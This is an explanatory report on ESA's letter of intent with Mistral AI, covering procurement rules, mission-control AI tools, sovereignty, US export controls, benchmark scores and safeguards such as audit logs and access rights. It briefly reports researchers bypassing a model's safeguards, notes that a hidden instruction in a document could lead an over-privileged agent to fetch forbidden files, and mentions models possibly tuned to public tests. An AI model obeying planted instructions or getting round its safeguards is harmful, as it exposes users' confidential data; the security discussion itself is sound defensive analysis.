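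ESA says the work will focus on four kinds of practical use. The examples here are illustrations, not ESA's:

- **Improving engineering work:** finding the 12 requirements out of 400 that no planned test covers.
- **Making knowledge easier to reach:** finding out how an earlier mission fixed a leaking valve.
- **Automating repetitive tasks:** drafting the same weekly status report from new data.
- **Supporting technical decisions that people make:** listing the evidence for and against delaying a test.

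A general-purpose assistant with access to the right documents could attempt all four, so the list barely narrows down what ESA might buy.

The commitment on infrastructure is also weak. ESA and Mistral will "examine approaches for deploying relevant AI capabilities on European infrastructure", with safeguards for matters such as security and sensitive information. They could meet this commitment by writing a study, without deploying anything. "European infrastructure" might mean ESA's own servers, Mistral's data centres or a public supercomputer, which would give ESA very different degrees of control.

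The two signatories' own statements sound more definite. Aschbacher speaks of developing AI solutions together. Mensch goes further, saying "we'll turn ESA's extraordinary data into high-impact services for the space industry". This suggests products for other companies as well as tools for ESA's staff, but ESA's summary of the letter mentions no such products. It is also unclear which data Mensch means. Most Copernicus satellite images are already free for anyone to download, but many engineering documents are confidential.

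### What the announcement leaves out

ESA gives no budget or schedule and names no new project. It doesn't say how long the letter remains in force, or whether either side can withdraw early. It also sets no measure of success, such as the number of engineers who still use a tool after six months or the share of answers that specialists judge correct. Without such a measure, ESA could describe almost any later activity as a result of the letter.

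There is nothing about exclusivity either, but ESA still seems free to use other models. Two days after announcing the letter, it was due to hold its webinar on adapting Meta's Llama to satellite communications.

The most important omission is probably the terms for data. These would determine whether Mistral can keep the questions that ESA's engineers enter in its cloud or train a model on them, and who owns a model that the two fine-tune on ESA's documents. The letter may already settle these points, or a later contract could.

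Letters of intent are usually vague. For example, ESA signed one with the French aircraft manufacturer Dassault Aviation in June 2025. ESA's announcement, *The European Space Agency and Dassault Aviation paving the way* (2025), describes a shared interest in "a closer relationship", particularly on orbital vehicles.

### A contract from the same month

ESA can be much more specific when it has bought something. On 10 September 2026, six days before the Mistral signing, ESA (2026) announced a service contract with The Exploration Company, a European start-up developing a cargo capsule called Nyx. The contract is worth up to €760 million, of which €310 million is for a demonstration flight to the International Space Station and €450 million is for two further optional cargo missions that ESA would confirm later.

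ESA's member states endorsed the idea in 2022, and ESA then chose two projects from several proposals and gave each €25 million. The member states confirmed the programme in November 2025. ESA opened the tender for the next phase in March 2026 and signed the contract six months later.

Even this announcement doesn't make clear whether the €310 million is the full cost of the demonstration or only ESA's share. ESA is providing 60% of the financing and private investors the other 40%. If €310 million is the full cost, ESA pays €186 million. If it is only ESA's share, the demonstration costs about €517 million in total. Still, an outsider can tell from the announcement what ESA has ordered, from whom, and after what competition, but can't tell any of this from the Mistral letter.

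On the same day, ESA signed a memorandum of understanding with Axiom Space, an American company developing a space station. The company describes the memorandum's purpose as broader cooperation on European access to low Earth orbit (Axiom Space, 2026). The Mistral letter is the same kind of agreement as this memorandum, unlike the Nyx contract.

Mistral has a firmer arrangement with France's armed forces ministry than its letter with ESA. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) reported in January that the ministry's forces, departments and affiliated research bodies could use Mistral's models, software and services on French infrastructure. A framework agreement in public purchasing normally fixes the terms on which buyers can place orders. ESA calls its letter a "strategic framework", but nothing in the announcement suggests that an ESA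 department can order anything under it.

### What a letter of intent usually binds

A letter of intent does not normally oblige the parties to go ahead. ESA would not have to buy anything from Mistral, and Mistral would not have to reserve staff or computers for ESA.

Individual clauses in a letter of intent can still be binding. Parties often agree to keep each other's information confidential, to pay their own costs, or not to negotiate with anyone else for a few months. Whether a clause is binding depends on its wording, not the letter's title, so nobody can rule out such clauses without reading the letter.

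National law may add some duties. The French civil code, for example, requires parties to negotiate in good faith. A company that breaks off talks improperly may have to cover the other side's wasted expenses, but not the profit the other side hoped to make from the contract. This would probably not help either party here, because ESA, although based in Paris, is an intergovernmental organisation with immunity from national courts in most matters, and disputes over its contracts normally go to arbitration.

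The practical effects probably matter more than the legal ones. Mistral's engineers get easier access to ESA's departments and learn what those departments need. ESA gets some influence over Mistral's priorities, and its staff can approach the company knowing that the director general approves.

### How ESA buys, and how Mistral could be paid

Before ESA could pay Mistral, it would need to define a task and set a budget for it. ESA would then normally publish an invitation to tender on its procurement website, esa-star. Companies submit bids, an evaluation board scores them, and ESA negotiates with the winner. Large purchases also go to a committee of member states for approval.

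ESA's founding convention makes competitive bidding the rule, except where it would conflict with other aims of the agency's industrial policy. ESA can also negotiate directly with one company in certain cases, such as when only that company can do the work, the need is urgent, or the work continues an existing contract.

Mistral could try to use the first of these exceptions, but its practice of releasing open-weight models weakens its case. If ESA wants an assistant that runs on one of those models, many IT companies can download the model and build the assistant, provided the licence allows it. Mistral would have a better case if ESA needed one of its closed models, or changes to a model that only Mistral's researchers could make.

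ESA also has to consider *geographical return*, the rule that each member state's industry should receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the state pays. ESA measures this by dividing a country's share of the contracts by its share of the contributions. If a country pays 20% of the costs and its companies get 15% of the work, the result is 0.75, and ESA should try to place more work there. The real calculation also gives more weight to technologically valuable work. On EU-funded programmes, ESA generally follows EU purchasing rules, which have no such requirement.

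A contract with Mistral would count mainly towards France's share. An ordinary software purchase would barely change that share, since a €2 million licence is about 0.02% of ESA's 2026 budget. The rule matters more for who can bid, because member states choose which of ESA's optional programmes to join, and tenders are usually open only to companies from the states that pay.

In a recent tender, for example, ESA (2025) invited proposals for simulation software and AI for space transport, which is close to the work Mistral bought Emmi to do. Applicants could discuss their ideas with ESA's experts at a pitch day before the formal competition. The competition was open until 27 February 2026 to organisations from states in ESA's future launchers programme.

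Mistral's rivals could therefore compete for most of the work the letter might lead to. Thirteen days after the signing, ESA was due to hold an information day in Frascati, Italy, on its *EOCognitiveLab Mission*, a planned experiment with AI on a group of cooperating Earth-observation satellites. The mission would fit well under "advanced AI capabilities for space", yet ESA invited all interested parties. Mistral may know more than its competitors about what ESA wants, and ESA would have to keep this from becoming an unfair advantage in a tender, for instance by giving every bidder the same background documents.

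Mistral could earn money from ESA's work without winning a tender itself, by supplying a company that wins one, as it may already do with DXC, or by charging ESA for use of its cloud. But if a contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it for ESA, Mistral may earn nothing.

### What "operational decision-making" could mean

ESA does not list mission control among the letter's three areas. In its announcement, ESA mentions "operational decision-making" only in a passage on what AI can do for the space sector in general. But it plans to combine Mistral's expertise with its own "operational activities", so mission control is a plausible area for future projects.

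The European Space Operations Centre (ESOC) in Darmstadt, Germany, controls many of ESA's spacecraft. In 2021 it began drawing up an AI roadmap, aiming to run twice as many missions by 2030. More than 70 specialists took part. The slides *Leveraging AI and automation to achieve innovation in operations* (De Canio, Palowski and Baker, 2022) list 27 possible uses, from which ESOC chose 14 priorities in five domains.

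| Domain | Example from the slides |
|---|---|
| Flight control teams and ground stations | Decision support for controllers |
| Preparing and simulating operations | Writing and checking operating procedures |
| Testing and validating systems | Creating test cases |
| Maintaining and running ground systems | Predicting when equipment needs maintenance |
| Monitoring satellite health | Detecting unusual readings from a spacecraft |

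By May 2025, ESA and its contractors had developed tools for nine of the 14 uses and started on two more, according to *Artificial Intelligence for mission operations automation roadmap* (De Canio, Ntagiou and colleagues, 2025). The last three were waiting for funding. In one of the clearest results, AI cut the time that planners for XMM-Newton, an orbiting X-ray telescope, spent on repetitive tasks to between a seventh and a third of what it had been. ESOC also reports that the benefits have exceeded its original business case, but does not give the figures.

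The most widely used tool is OCAI, the Operations Companion. If a heater on a spacecraft fails, the controller needs the right procedure, earlier reports of the same fault and the log of recent commands. These may be in three different systems, which OCAI searches together. *Bridging ESA Innovations with Commercial Space Operations* (Madhogaria, Nidugala et al., 2025) explains that OCAI combines embedding search with keyword search, which works well for exact codes. It also has a knowledge graph, a database of connections such as which commands affect which component.

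OCAI has spread steadily to more missions. An early version of ESA's web page on the roadmap lists six, a later version, ESA's *A²I Roadmap*, lists ten, and Madhogaria and colleagues list 14. At first OCAI could find documents but not answer questions. ESA was buying the ability to answer questions through its General Support Technology Programme, one of its optional programmes, and developers were still adding language models in May 2025.

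A newer tool, AIIA, helps engineers investigate faults at ground stations. Its assistant, Engi, is a RAG system that searches incident logs, reports, emails and chats. Unlike EVE, Engi has a separate model to check its answers. AIIA can also suggest a cause for a new incident by finding the most similar past incidents and choosing their most common cause. Policella, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Innovating Space Operations with AI*, write that the interface was finished but that they were still working to reduce Engi's hallucinations.

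Much of the roadmap doesn't need a language model. AIIA also monitors the atomic clocks that keep ground stations synchronised. An early version, tried on five years of past measurements from stations in Spain and Argentina, detected several faults about a week in advance on average, including one the clock team had missed at the time. A company that mainly sells language models would have less to offer for this kind of work, though Emmi's work on simulation might be useful elsewhere in the roadmap.

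None of these accounts mentions a Mistral model. The only language model they name is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which AIIA's assistant uses. OCAI's developers don't say which model they use. ESA doesn't say which model it uses for a separate assistant that is in place on two missions and helps find the causes of spacecraft faults. Either model could be from Mistral, but there is no evidence that it is.

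Mission control could be a good opening for Mistral because ESA wants to rely on European AI, and one of its mission-control assistants depends on an American model. Policella and colleagues tried several open models during development and have a standard set of questions for comparing versions, so they could test a Mistral model without rebuilding the system. The model would probably have to run on ESA's machines. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026) notes that much mission-operations data is too sensitive for cloud services.

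Mistral would also be entering a field with established suppliers. Policella and colleagues include staff from the companies Solenix, Starion and Airbus and from research institutes in Germany and Italy. Telespazio Germany leads another consortium, which is automating mission preparation and will test its tools at ESOC and Eumetsat. Mistral might find it simplest to enter the field by supplying a model to one of these groups.

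### Reactions and what has followed

The first press reports mostly restated ESA's announcement, sometimes in stronger terms. On 24 September, Télé Satellite et Numérique's *ESA et Mistral renforcent leur coopération sur l'intelligence artificielle* described the letter as an agreement to develop secure and sovereign AI, whereas ESA had written of exploring opportunities. *ESA et Mistral unissent leurs forces pour accélérer l’IA en Europe* (Belfiore, 2026), published the same day, said the partners wanted to set terms for deploying the technology on European infrastructure, which goes slightly further than ESA's wording about examining approaches. A week later, the Russian report *Европейское космическое агентство и Mistral договорились вместе развивать ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026) stayed closer to the announcement, describing a joint study of how language models might help with ESA's scientific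 and operational tasks.

No contract based on the letter appears to have become public by early December 2026. One may have been signed without an announcement or still be in preparation, because agencies rarely issue press releases about small software purchases and eleven weeks is a short time for a tender. The Exploration Company's tender took six months, after years of preparation.

EVE's public launch and the GitLab assistant's switch to Large 4 both came after the signing. But the EVE team had planned the launch long before, and ESA has not linked the GitLab assistant's switch to the letter.

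Another intergovernmental organisation, the European particle physics laboratory CERN, has announced a cooperation with Mistral on AI for science.

If the letter leads to paid work, the first public sign could be a tender on esa-star for a language model on European servers, or a contractor's press release that mentions Mistral in passing, as DXC's did in 2025.

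## Keeping ESA's data and tools under European control

When ESA announced the letter, it cited a growing demand for "trusted and sovereign AI capabilities" in the space sector. *Sovereign AI* usually means AI whose supply, data and operation a state or region can control without depending on foreign firms or governments. By that definition, none of the tools described so far is fully sovereign, because each depends on several suppliers, at least one of them American. It is more useful to ask who controls each part of a system and what they could do with that control.

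### Who controls each layer

A company that hosts a model can switch it off and may be able to read users' questions. A chip maker can normally do neither once it has delivered the chips, but it can refuse to sell more. The table below covers seven layers like these for ASK ESA, EVE's pilot and Mistral's own cloud.

| Layer | ASK ESA | EVE's pilot | Mistral's own cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Mistral 7B, open | EVE-Instruct, open, built on a Mistral model | Mistral's open and closed models |
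| Supporting software | Open-source tools, mostly American | Chinese search models, German database | Mistral's own platform |
| Data centre | ESA's premises | RunPod and Amazon (US) | Mistral's sites in Europe |
| Chips | Nvidia (US) | Nvidia (US) | Nvidia (US) |
| Operating company | DXC (US), Orange Business (France) | Pi School (Italy), on American clouds | Mistral (France) |
| Owners | ESA owns the servers; DXC has shareholders in New York | American companies own the clouds | Founders and investors from Europe, the US and South Korea |
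| Law | ESA's own rules; US law for DXC | EU law for Pi School; US law for the clouds | French and EU law |

ASK ESA does best on European control, partly because of Orange Business, part of the French telecoms group Orange. ESA placed the prototype on a virtual machine in its private cloud, which Orange Business has run since 2011, according to the company's *A secure way to boost computing power and handle growing data volumes*. ESA owns the equipment, which is in Germany, Italy and Belgium, and has an agreed amount of AI processing power available on demand. If DXC left, ESA would still have the servers, the documents and the model. It would need people who understood DXC's software, but ESA had planned to let its own specialists work on the code.

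EVE's pilot used a French base model but was under much less European control, because American companies ran the model and held the accounts and chat histories. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can obtain court orders for data that American cloud companies control, even on servers in Europe. This hardly matters for questions about published papers, but it might matter for a contractor's test report.

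The search models' Chinese developer, Alibaba, doesn't see the questions if someone else runs the models, and it can't withdraw copies already downloaded. This makes the models' Chinese origin less worrying than it sounds. The team could also replace them, but it would have to recompute all 4.2 million embeddings, which would take about 12 hours at 100 passages a second.

### The American export controls of June 2026

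On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

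Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says many weaker models could find the same ones. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Users worldwide got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

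Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the US State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" (Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (quoted in Nolan (2026), *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The French AI and Digital Council, France's official advisory body on AI, wrote in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that the "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical.

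The immediate damage was probably small. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) describes the shock of losing systems that companies had built into their daily operations. But Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and those that had could go back to an older model. Neither Nolan nor Birchall names a European organisation whose work stopped. European users were clearly worse off than Americans in one respect, because the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American.

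The precedent set by the US restrictions on Anthropic's models matters more than the 19 days they lasted. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government then reportedly completed a framework for such models in August but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models it covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

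ESA is not known to have used either of Anthropic's withdrawn models. If it had built a tool on one of them, such an order would have cut off nearly all its staff, since few of them are American. The agency's engineers already know this problem from hardware, because American export rules have long restricted the use of US satellite parts. Some European manufacturers advertise products that contain no US parts.

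### The case for a European supplier

An order like the one in June takes effect through the company that hosts the model, so it can't remove a file from a server in Darmstadt. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. A copy of Qwen or Meta's Llama on ESA's own machines would therefore have kept working in June. To protect itself against a sudden cut-off, ESA mainly needs the weights and somewhere to run them, whatever the developer's nationality.

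A European supplier helps with what ESA can't download, such as closed models, cloud services, future versions, support from the people who trained the model, and the terms for handling data. With Fable 5, for example, Anthropic required that customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but an agency whose prompts contain contractors' secrets would rather set such terms itself, or at least dispute them under European law.

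Unlike a bank, ESA also has an industrial reason to buy from Mistral, because it exists partly to build up European industry. According to Nolan, the EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside, and the US and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. Poncet's slides included "Mistral AI is European" among the points in ASK ESA's favour.

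On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission proposed new laws to support European chips, cloud services and AI. One is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. But only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong sovereignty standard, and critics called the package feeble. The proposals would not automatically bind ESA, which isn't part of the EU, though they could affect the programmes it runs with EU money.

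"European" also covers several governments with different interests. Mistral is subject to French and EU law, while ESA's members include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway, which are outside the EU. A British engineer who uses Mistral's cloud therefore depends on decisions made by France and the EU. There is no sign that France would cut off anyone's access, but until June many people would have said the same about the United States.

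### How far behind is Mistral?

The main argument against relying on Mistral is that its models are weaker. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an index that combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, listed in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

Mistral's Large 4, previewed in October 2026, scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index. This was the highest score for a model from outside the US and China, but open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored higher (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). It ranked 64th of 225 entries, according to the Taiwanese site 蕃新聞's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). The rank looks worse than it is because the index lists some models several times with different settings.

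On 27 October, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index, in which 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers. Large 4's score fell to 25. Mistral's final version, at its highest setting, has since scored 26.

| Model | Developer | Score on the new index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 58 |
| Mistral Large 4, highest setting | Mistral (France) | 26 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | 25 |
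| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral (France) | 5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral (France) | 4 |

The scores for Mistral's models come from Artificial Analysis, and the other two scores come from Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Opus 5.5's score did not change. The twelve may have lost points because their developers had tuned them to the public tests, or because their training data included test questions.

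The best closed model's lead over the best downloadable one grew from 12 points to 26. If Opus 5.5 was the best closed model in that comparison, the best downloadable one scored about 32, six points above Large 4, and was probably Chinese. American companies have released stronger closed models since, so Mistral is now further from the top. When Mistral announced Large 4, it said the model significantly outperformed every open-weight model from the US or Europe, but on this index Large 4 leads Meta's model by one point.

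Mistral has improved quickly, though. Its best model on this index, Medium 3.5, scored 5 when Aschbacher and Mensch signed the letter in September.

### Which of ESA's tasks need a stronger model?

The gap hardly matters for much of what ASK ESA does. If an engineer asks what an acronym means or how hot a battery may get, the hard part is finding the right passage, and almost any recent model can restate it. Atrio and colleagues found that EVE-Instruct, a small model, scored 96.4 on open questions without documents, while the much larger GPT-4.1 scored 96.5.

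The gap matters more when a task has many steps and an early mistake spoils the later ones. ESA's programmers would notice it when they asked GitLab's assistant to change several files at once. It would also matter for the agents planned for EVE, which would have to find satellite data, download it and compute something from it. Comparing two 300-page design documents is another example, and EVE-Instruct was already weak at answering from documents. Speed may also be a problem, since Large 4 at its highest setting takes an average of 15 minutes for each task in the index.

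Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, argues that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match the American ones. She told Nolan that if the difference in performance is only a few percentage points, closing it may not be worth the cost. This argument is good for document search but weaker for coding agents, where the difference is 32 points out of 100.

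ESA can use different models for different tasks. A scientist writing a script for public Sentinel-2 images could use the best American model, because nothing confidential is involved and losing access would cause only a few days' inconvenience. The same scientist would need a model on ESA's premises to work with a contractor's bid. In Birchall's article, Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, gives businesses similar advice. He treats sovereignty as a matter of degree and recommends keeping control of the most important parts of a system.

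In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 43% of organisations said that cost and performance outweighed sovereignty in their decisions. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that businesses were still resisting it after the June order, arguing that isolation leads to inefficiency.

Cost is a weak argument against Mistral. Large 4 costs $0.70 per million tokens read and $2.10 per million written on Mistral's cloud, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). A question with 7,000 tokens of passages and a 500-token answer would cost about 0.6 cents. If 4,000 people asked ten such questions on each of 220 working days, ESA would pay about $52,000 a year, or a few times that if the model reasoned at length before answering. Running the model on ESA's own servers would probably cost far more, so ESA would do it to keep control of its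 data and tools.

### Dependence on Mistral, and Mistral's dependence on others

A European supplier can also fail, raise its prices or lose interest. ESA would be in a fairly good position if this happened, provided it used open weights, because it could keep running an old model without the developer. ASK ESA's design also allows for other language models. ESA would find it harder to replace a model that Mistral had fine-tuned for it, or an agent built with Mistral's own tools. A simple precaution would be to keep a few hundred test questions for each assistant and try them on a second supplier's model twice a year, so that ESA knew how a switch would affect the answers before it had to make one.

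Mistral in turn depends on American chips. It trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors in its own European data centres, Maier reports. If the United States stopped the sale of such chips to Europe, the installed ones would still run, but Mistral could not expand and would slowly run out of spares. Europe has no alternative of its own at this scale. It has some leverage, because chip makers need machines from the Dutch company ASML to produce the most advanced processors. Mistral's dependence on Nvidia is no reason to prefer an American supplier, because ESA would then rely on American companies for more than the chips.

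The investors are a smaller concern, because owning shares does not give them access to customers' data, and France screens foreign investments in AI companies and can block a takeover. Samsung led Mistral's €3 billion funding round in September 2026. Investors in that round together received about 14% of the company, if the valuation of just over €21 billion includes the new money. ASML led the previous round and took about 11%. American venture capital funds and Nvidia also hold shares. Mistral has not published a full list of its shareholders' voting rights, so outsiders can't tell how much influence each has.

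Mistral benefits from these worries. Nolan reported in October that it was pitching Large 4 to businesses that feared losing access to closed models.

### What a traceable answer contains

ESA and Mistral promise "appropriate safeguards for security, resilience, traceability, auditability and the protection of sensitive information", but ESA's announcement defines none of them.

Traceability should mean that a reader can follow each claim in an answer to its evidence. If an engineer asks how hot a battery cell may get while charging, a traceable answer would give the limit, such as 45°C, along with the document's number and issue, the section, the sentence that states the limit, and the approval date. It would also include a warning if there were a newer issue or if another document gave a different limit, such as 40°C.

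A list of sources under the answer is a weaker safeguard. In its slides, ESA promised that ASK ESA's users would see which documents "influenced" an answer, but the software can show for certain only which passages it gave to the model. The model may have produced 45°C from its training data instead. The engineer, or a separate checking program, still has to confirm that the cited sentence supports the claim.

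### What an auditable log contains

An audit usually happens much later, after something has gone wrong. SatNews reported in May 2026 from a conference on small satellites that European defence buyers needed to be able to review an incident six months afterwards. ESA is a civilian agency, but its failure investigations have the same need. For each answer, the log would have to include:

- who asked, when, and with what access rights
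- the question as typed and as the system rewrote it
- the passages it retrieved, with the issue number of each document
- the exact version of the model, its instructions and its settings
- the full answer and the result of any automatic check
- what the user did next, such as copying the answer into a review comment.

EVE logs every action in its interface, which is a good start. Users could change the model and its temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choices are, so a log without those settings would be hard to interpret.

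Investigators may also want to run the question again, which is one of the better arguments for open weights. EVE-Instruct's weights take up about 48 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and ESA could keep a copy for the decades a mission may last. The supplier of a closed model may retire a version after a year or two. Even with the same weights, small differences in how processors round numbers can change the wording of the answer, so ESA would have to keep the original answer as well.

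Such a log is sensitive because it contains everything that engineers asked and parts of the documents they read. Only a few people should be able to open it, and nobody should be able to edit it unnoticed. A common way to detect edits is to store with each entry a short code computed from that entry and the code before it. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to change every later code, so comparing the latest code with a separately stored copy would reveal the edit.

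### Access rights in document search

The simplest way to enforce access rights is to store each document's permissions with every passage taken from it and to search only the passages that the user may read.

Checking permissions only after the search can leave useful material out of an answer. If the system picks the ten best passages and then removes eight that are off limits, the engineer gets an answer based on the remaining two and may never learn that the passages ranked 11th and 12th were permitted. The stored permissions also have to be kept up to date. If a contractor's engineer leaves a project on Monday and the system copies permissions once a week, that engineer could keep reading the project's documents through the assistant until the next copy.

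Embeddings need the same protection as the documents they come from, because researchers have shown that a program can often reconstruct much of a text from its embedding. Fine-tuning on confidential documents is riskier. Fine-tuning a model on a company's bid stores some of that information in parameters shared by every user, and no permission check can separate it out. It is safer to keep such documents out of the training data and give the model access to them only through search.

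Agents raise a further problem because they can act as well as read. An agent should have the same permissions as the person who gave it the task. If it has an administrator's permissions instead, a cleverly worded request or an instruction hidden in a document could make it fetch files that the user is not allowed to see.

Orange Business is dividing ESA's cloud into zones so that an intruder in one can't easily move to another. These zones don't control which engineers may read which bids.

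### What human-led decisions require

The letter covers AI that supports "human-led technical decision-making". According to SatNews, Stewart Hall of the satellite company Telespazio said that for military missions, a later review must be able to trace any decision to an accountable person. SatNews quotes no rule for civilian missions. If ESA followed the same rule, a named engineer would need to approve each decision, see the evidence, have time to read it and be able to reject the tool's advice without giving a reason.

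Time for engineers to check an AI assistant's work is probably the hardest of these to guarantee. Suppose an assistant goes through 400 requirements and reports that 12 have no planned test. An engineer will check those 12, but the dangerous mistakes are among the other 388, which nobody checks because the assistant didn't flag them. The engineer could check 60 of the 388 at random. If all 60 have a test, the engineer can be about 95% confident that at most 19 of the 388 (5%) lack one. That may be enough for a minor instrument, but somebody should check all 400 requirements for a crewed capsule.

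The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), through which ESA, national agencies and industry write common standards, published a *Machine learning handbook* in November 2024. The handbook gives advice, whereas ECSS standards contain requirements that ESA can write into contracts. It is mainly for engineers who build learned components into space systems, so it is more useful for a fault detector than for a document assistant. ECSS's software standards may help more with assistants. They divide software into four categories by how serious a failure would be and require more checks for the higher ones. An assistant that only finds documents would be in a low category, while one that wrote commands for a spacecraft would be in a much higher one unless people and conventional software checked every command.

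### Breaches of ESA's own systems

Keeping data on European servers does not protect it from hackers. On 30 December 2025, ESA confirmed a breach of what it described as a very small number of servers outside its corporate network, which engineers used for unclassified work with the scientific community. The attacker claimed to have taken about 200 gigabytes, including source code and access tokens, which let programs log in without a password. In January 2026, another group claimed to have stolen 500 gigabytes, including contractors' documents. ESA said it was informing the judicial authorities so that they could open a criminal inquiry. It does not appear to have confirmed either amount.

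Neither incident is known to have involved an AI assistant. But an assistant that searches many archives is a tempting target, because it gathers their contents in one index and may hold the access tokens for all of them. An intruder could ask it for the interesting reports instead of working out which of six databases held them. ESA could reduce the risk by giving each archive its own index and raising an alarm when one account suddenly asks hundreds of questions.

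### Does the EU's AI Act apply to ESA?

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act legally applies to ESA, and in practice it probably doesn't. The Act covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and ESA has its headquarters in Paris. The Act exempts international organisations only for certain cooperation on policing and justice, which suggests that its drafters thought it could otherwise apply to them. But ESA is not an EU body, and its immunity would make it very hard for a national regulator to inspect or fine it. ESA also has its own rules on personal data, in place of the EU's.

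Most of ESA's assistants would face few obligations under the Act anyway. Its strictest rules for users apply to high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants but not software that searches test reports. The Act also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research.

The Act does bind ESA's European suppliers. Mistral has to document its models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, Mistral has further duties, including safety testing and reporting serious incidents. Large 4 probably passed that threshold. 蕃新聞 puts the training time at about two months, or 5 million seconds. If each of the 3,800 processors performed 10¹⁵ useful calculations per second, the total is about 2 × 10²⁵. ESA could ask for the documents in any contract with Mistral, whether or not the Act applies to the agency.
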